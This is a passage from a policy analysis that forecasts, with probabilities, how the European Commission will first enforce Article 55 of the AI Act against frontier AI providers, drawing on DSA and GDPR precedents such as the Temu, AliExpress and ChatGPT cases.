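| The first decision finding a breach of Article 55 will rest mainly on process failures, such as a poor assessment, a broken promise or a late report | 80% | A decision resting mainly on the finding that a provider followed a well-documented framework but accepted too much risk |
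| The Commission will request measures or accept binding commitments from a frontier provider before it fines one | 70% | A fine on any frontier provider before either of those steps |
| The first decision finding safeguards against misuse too weak will rely on tests by the Commission or experts it appointed | 65% | A decision resting only on the provider's documents, incident reports or outside research |

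The first prediction has the best support. The Commission fined Temu for its assessment alone, and the Italian authority criticised OpenAI for writing key documents after launching ChatGPT. Process failures are also easier to prove, as Larkfield's unread conversations show. The main evidence against the prediction is the AliExpress decision, in which the Commission found failures of both assessment and mitigation.

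The DSA and GDPR precedents suggest that regulators may seek changes from a frontier AI provider before fining it. The Commission accepted commitments from TikTok and AliExpress before it imposed its first DSA fine, on X, and Italy restricted ChatGPT long before it fined OpenAI. But under the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can order mitigations, while it could fine a company for a misleading reply to an information request without any evaluation. A serious incident would also increase the political pressure for a quick fine.

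The third prediction follows from the Commission's test purchases on Temu and AliExpress. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the Commission may lack the staff or access to evaluate a model soon. The first Article 55 decision may not show whether this prediction is right, because the Commission can prove a late report or an ignored backlog from documents.
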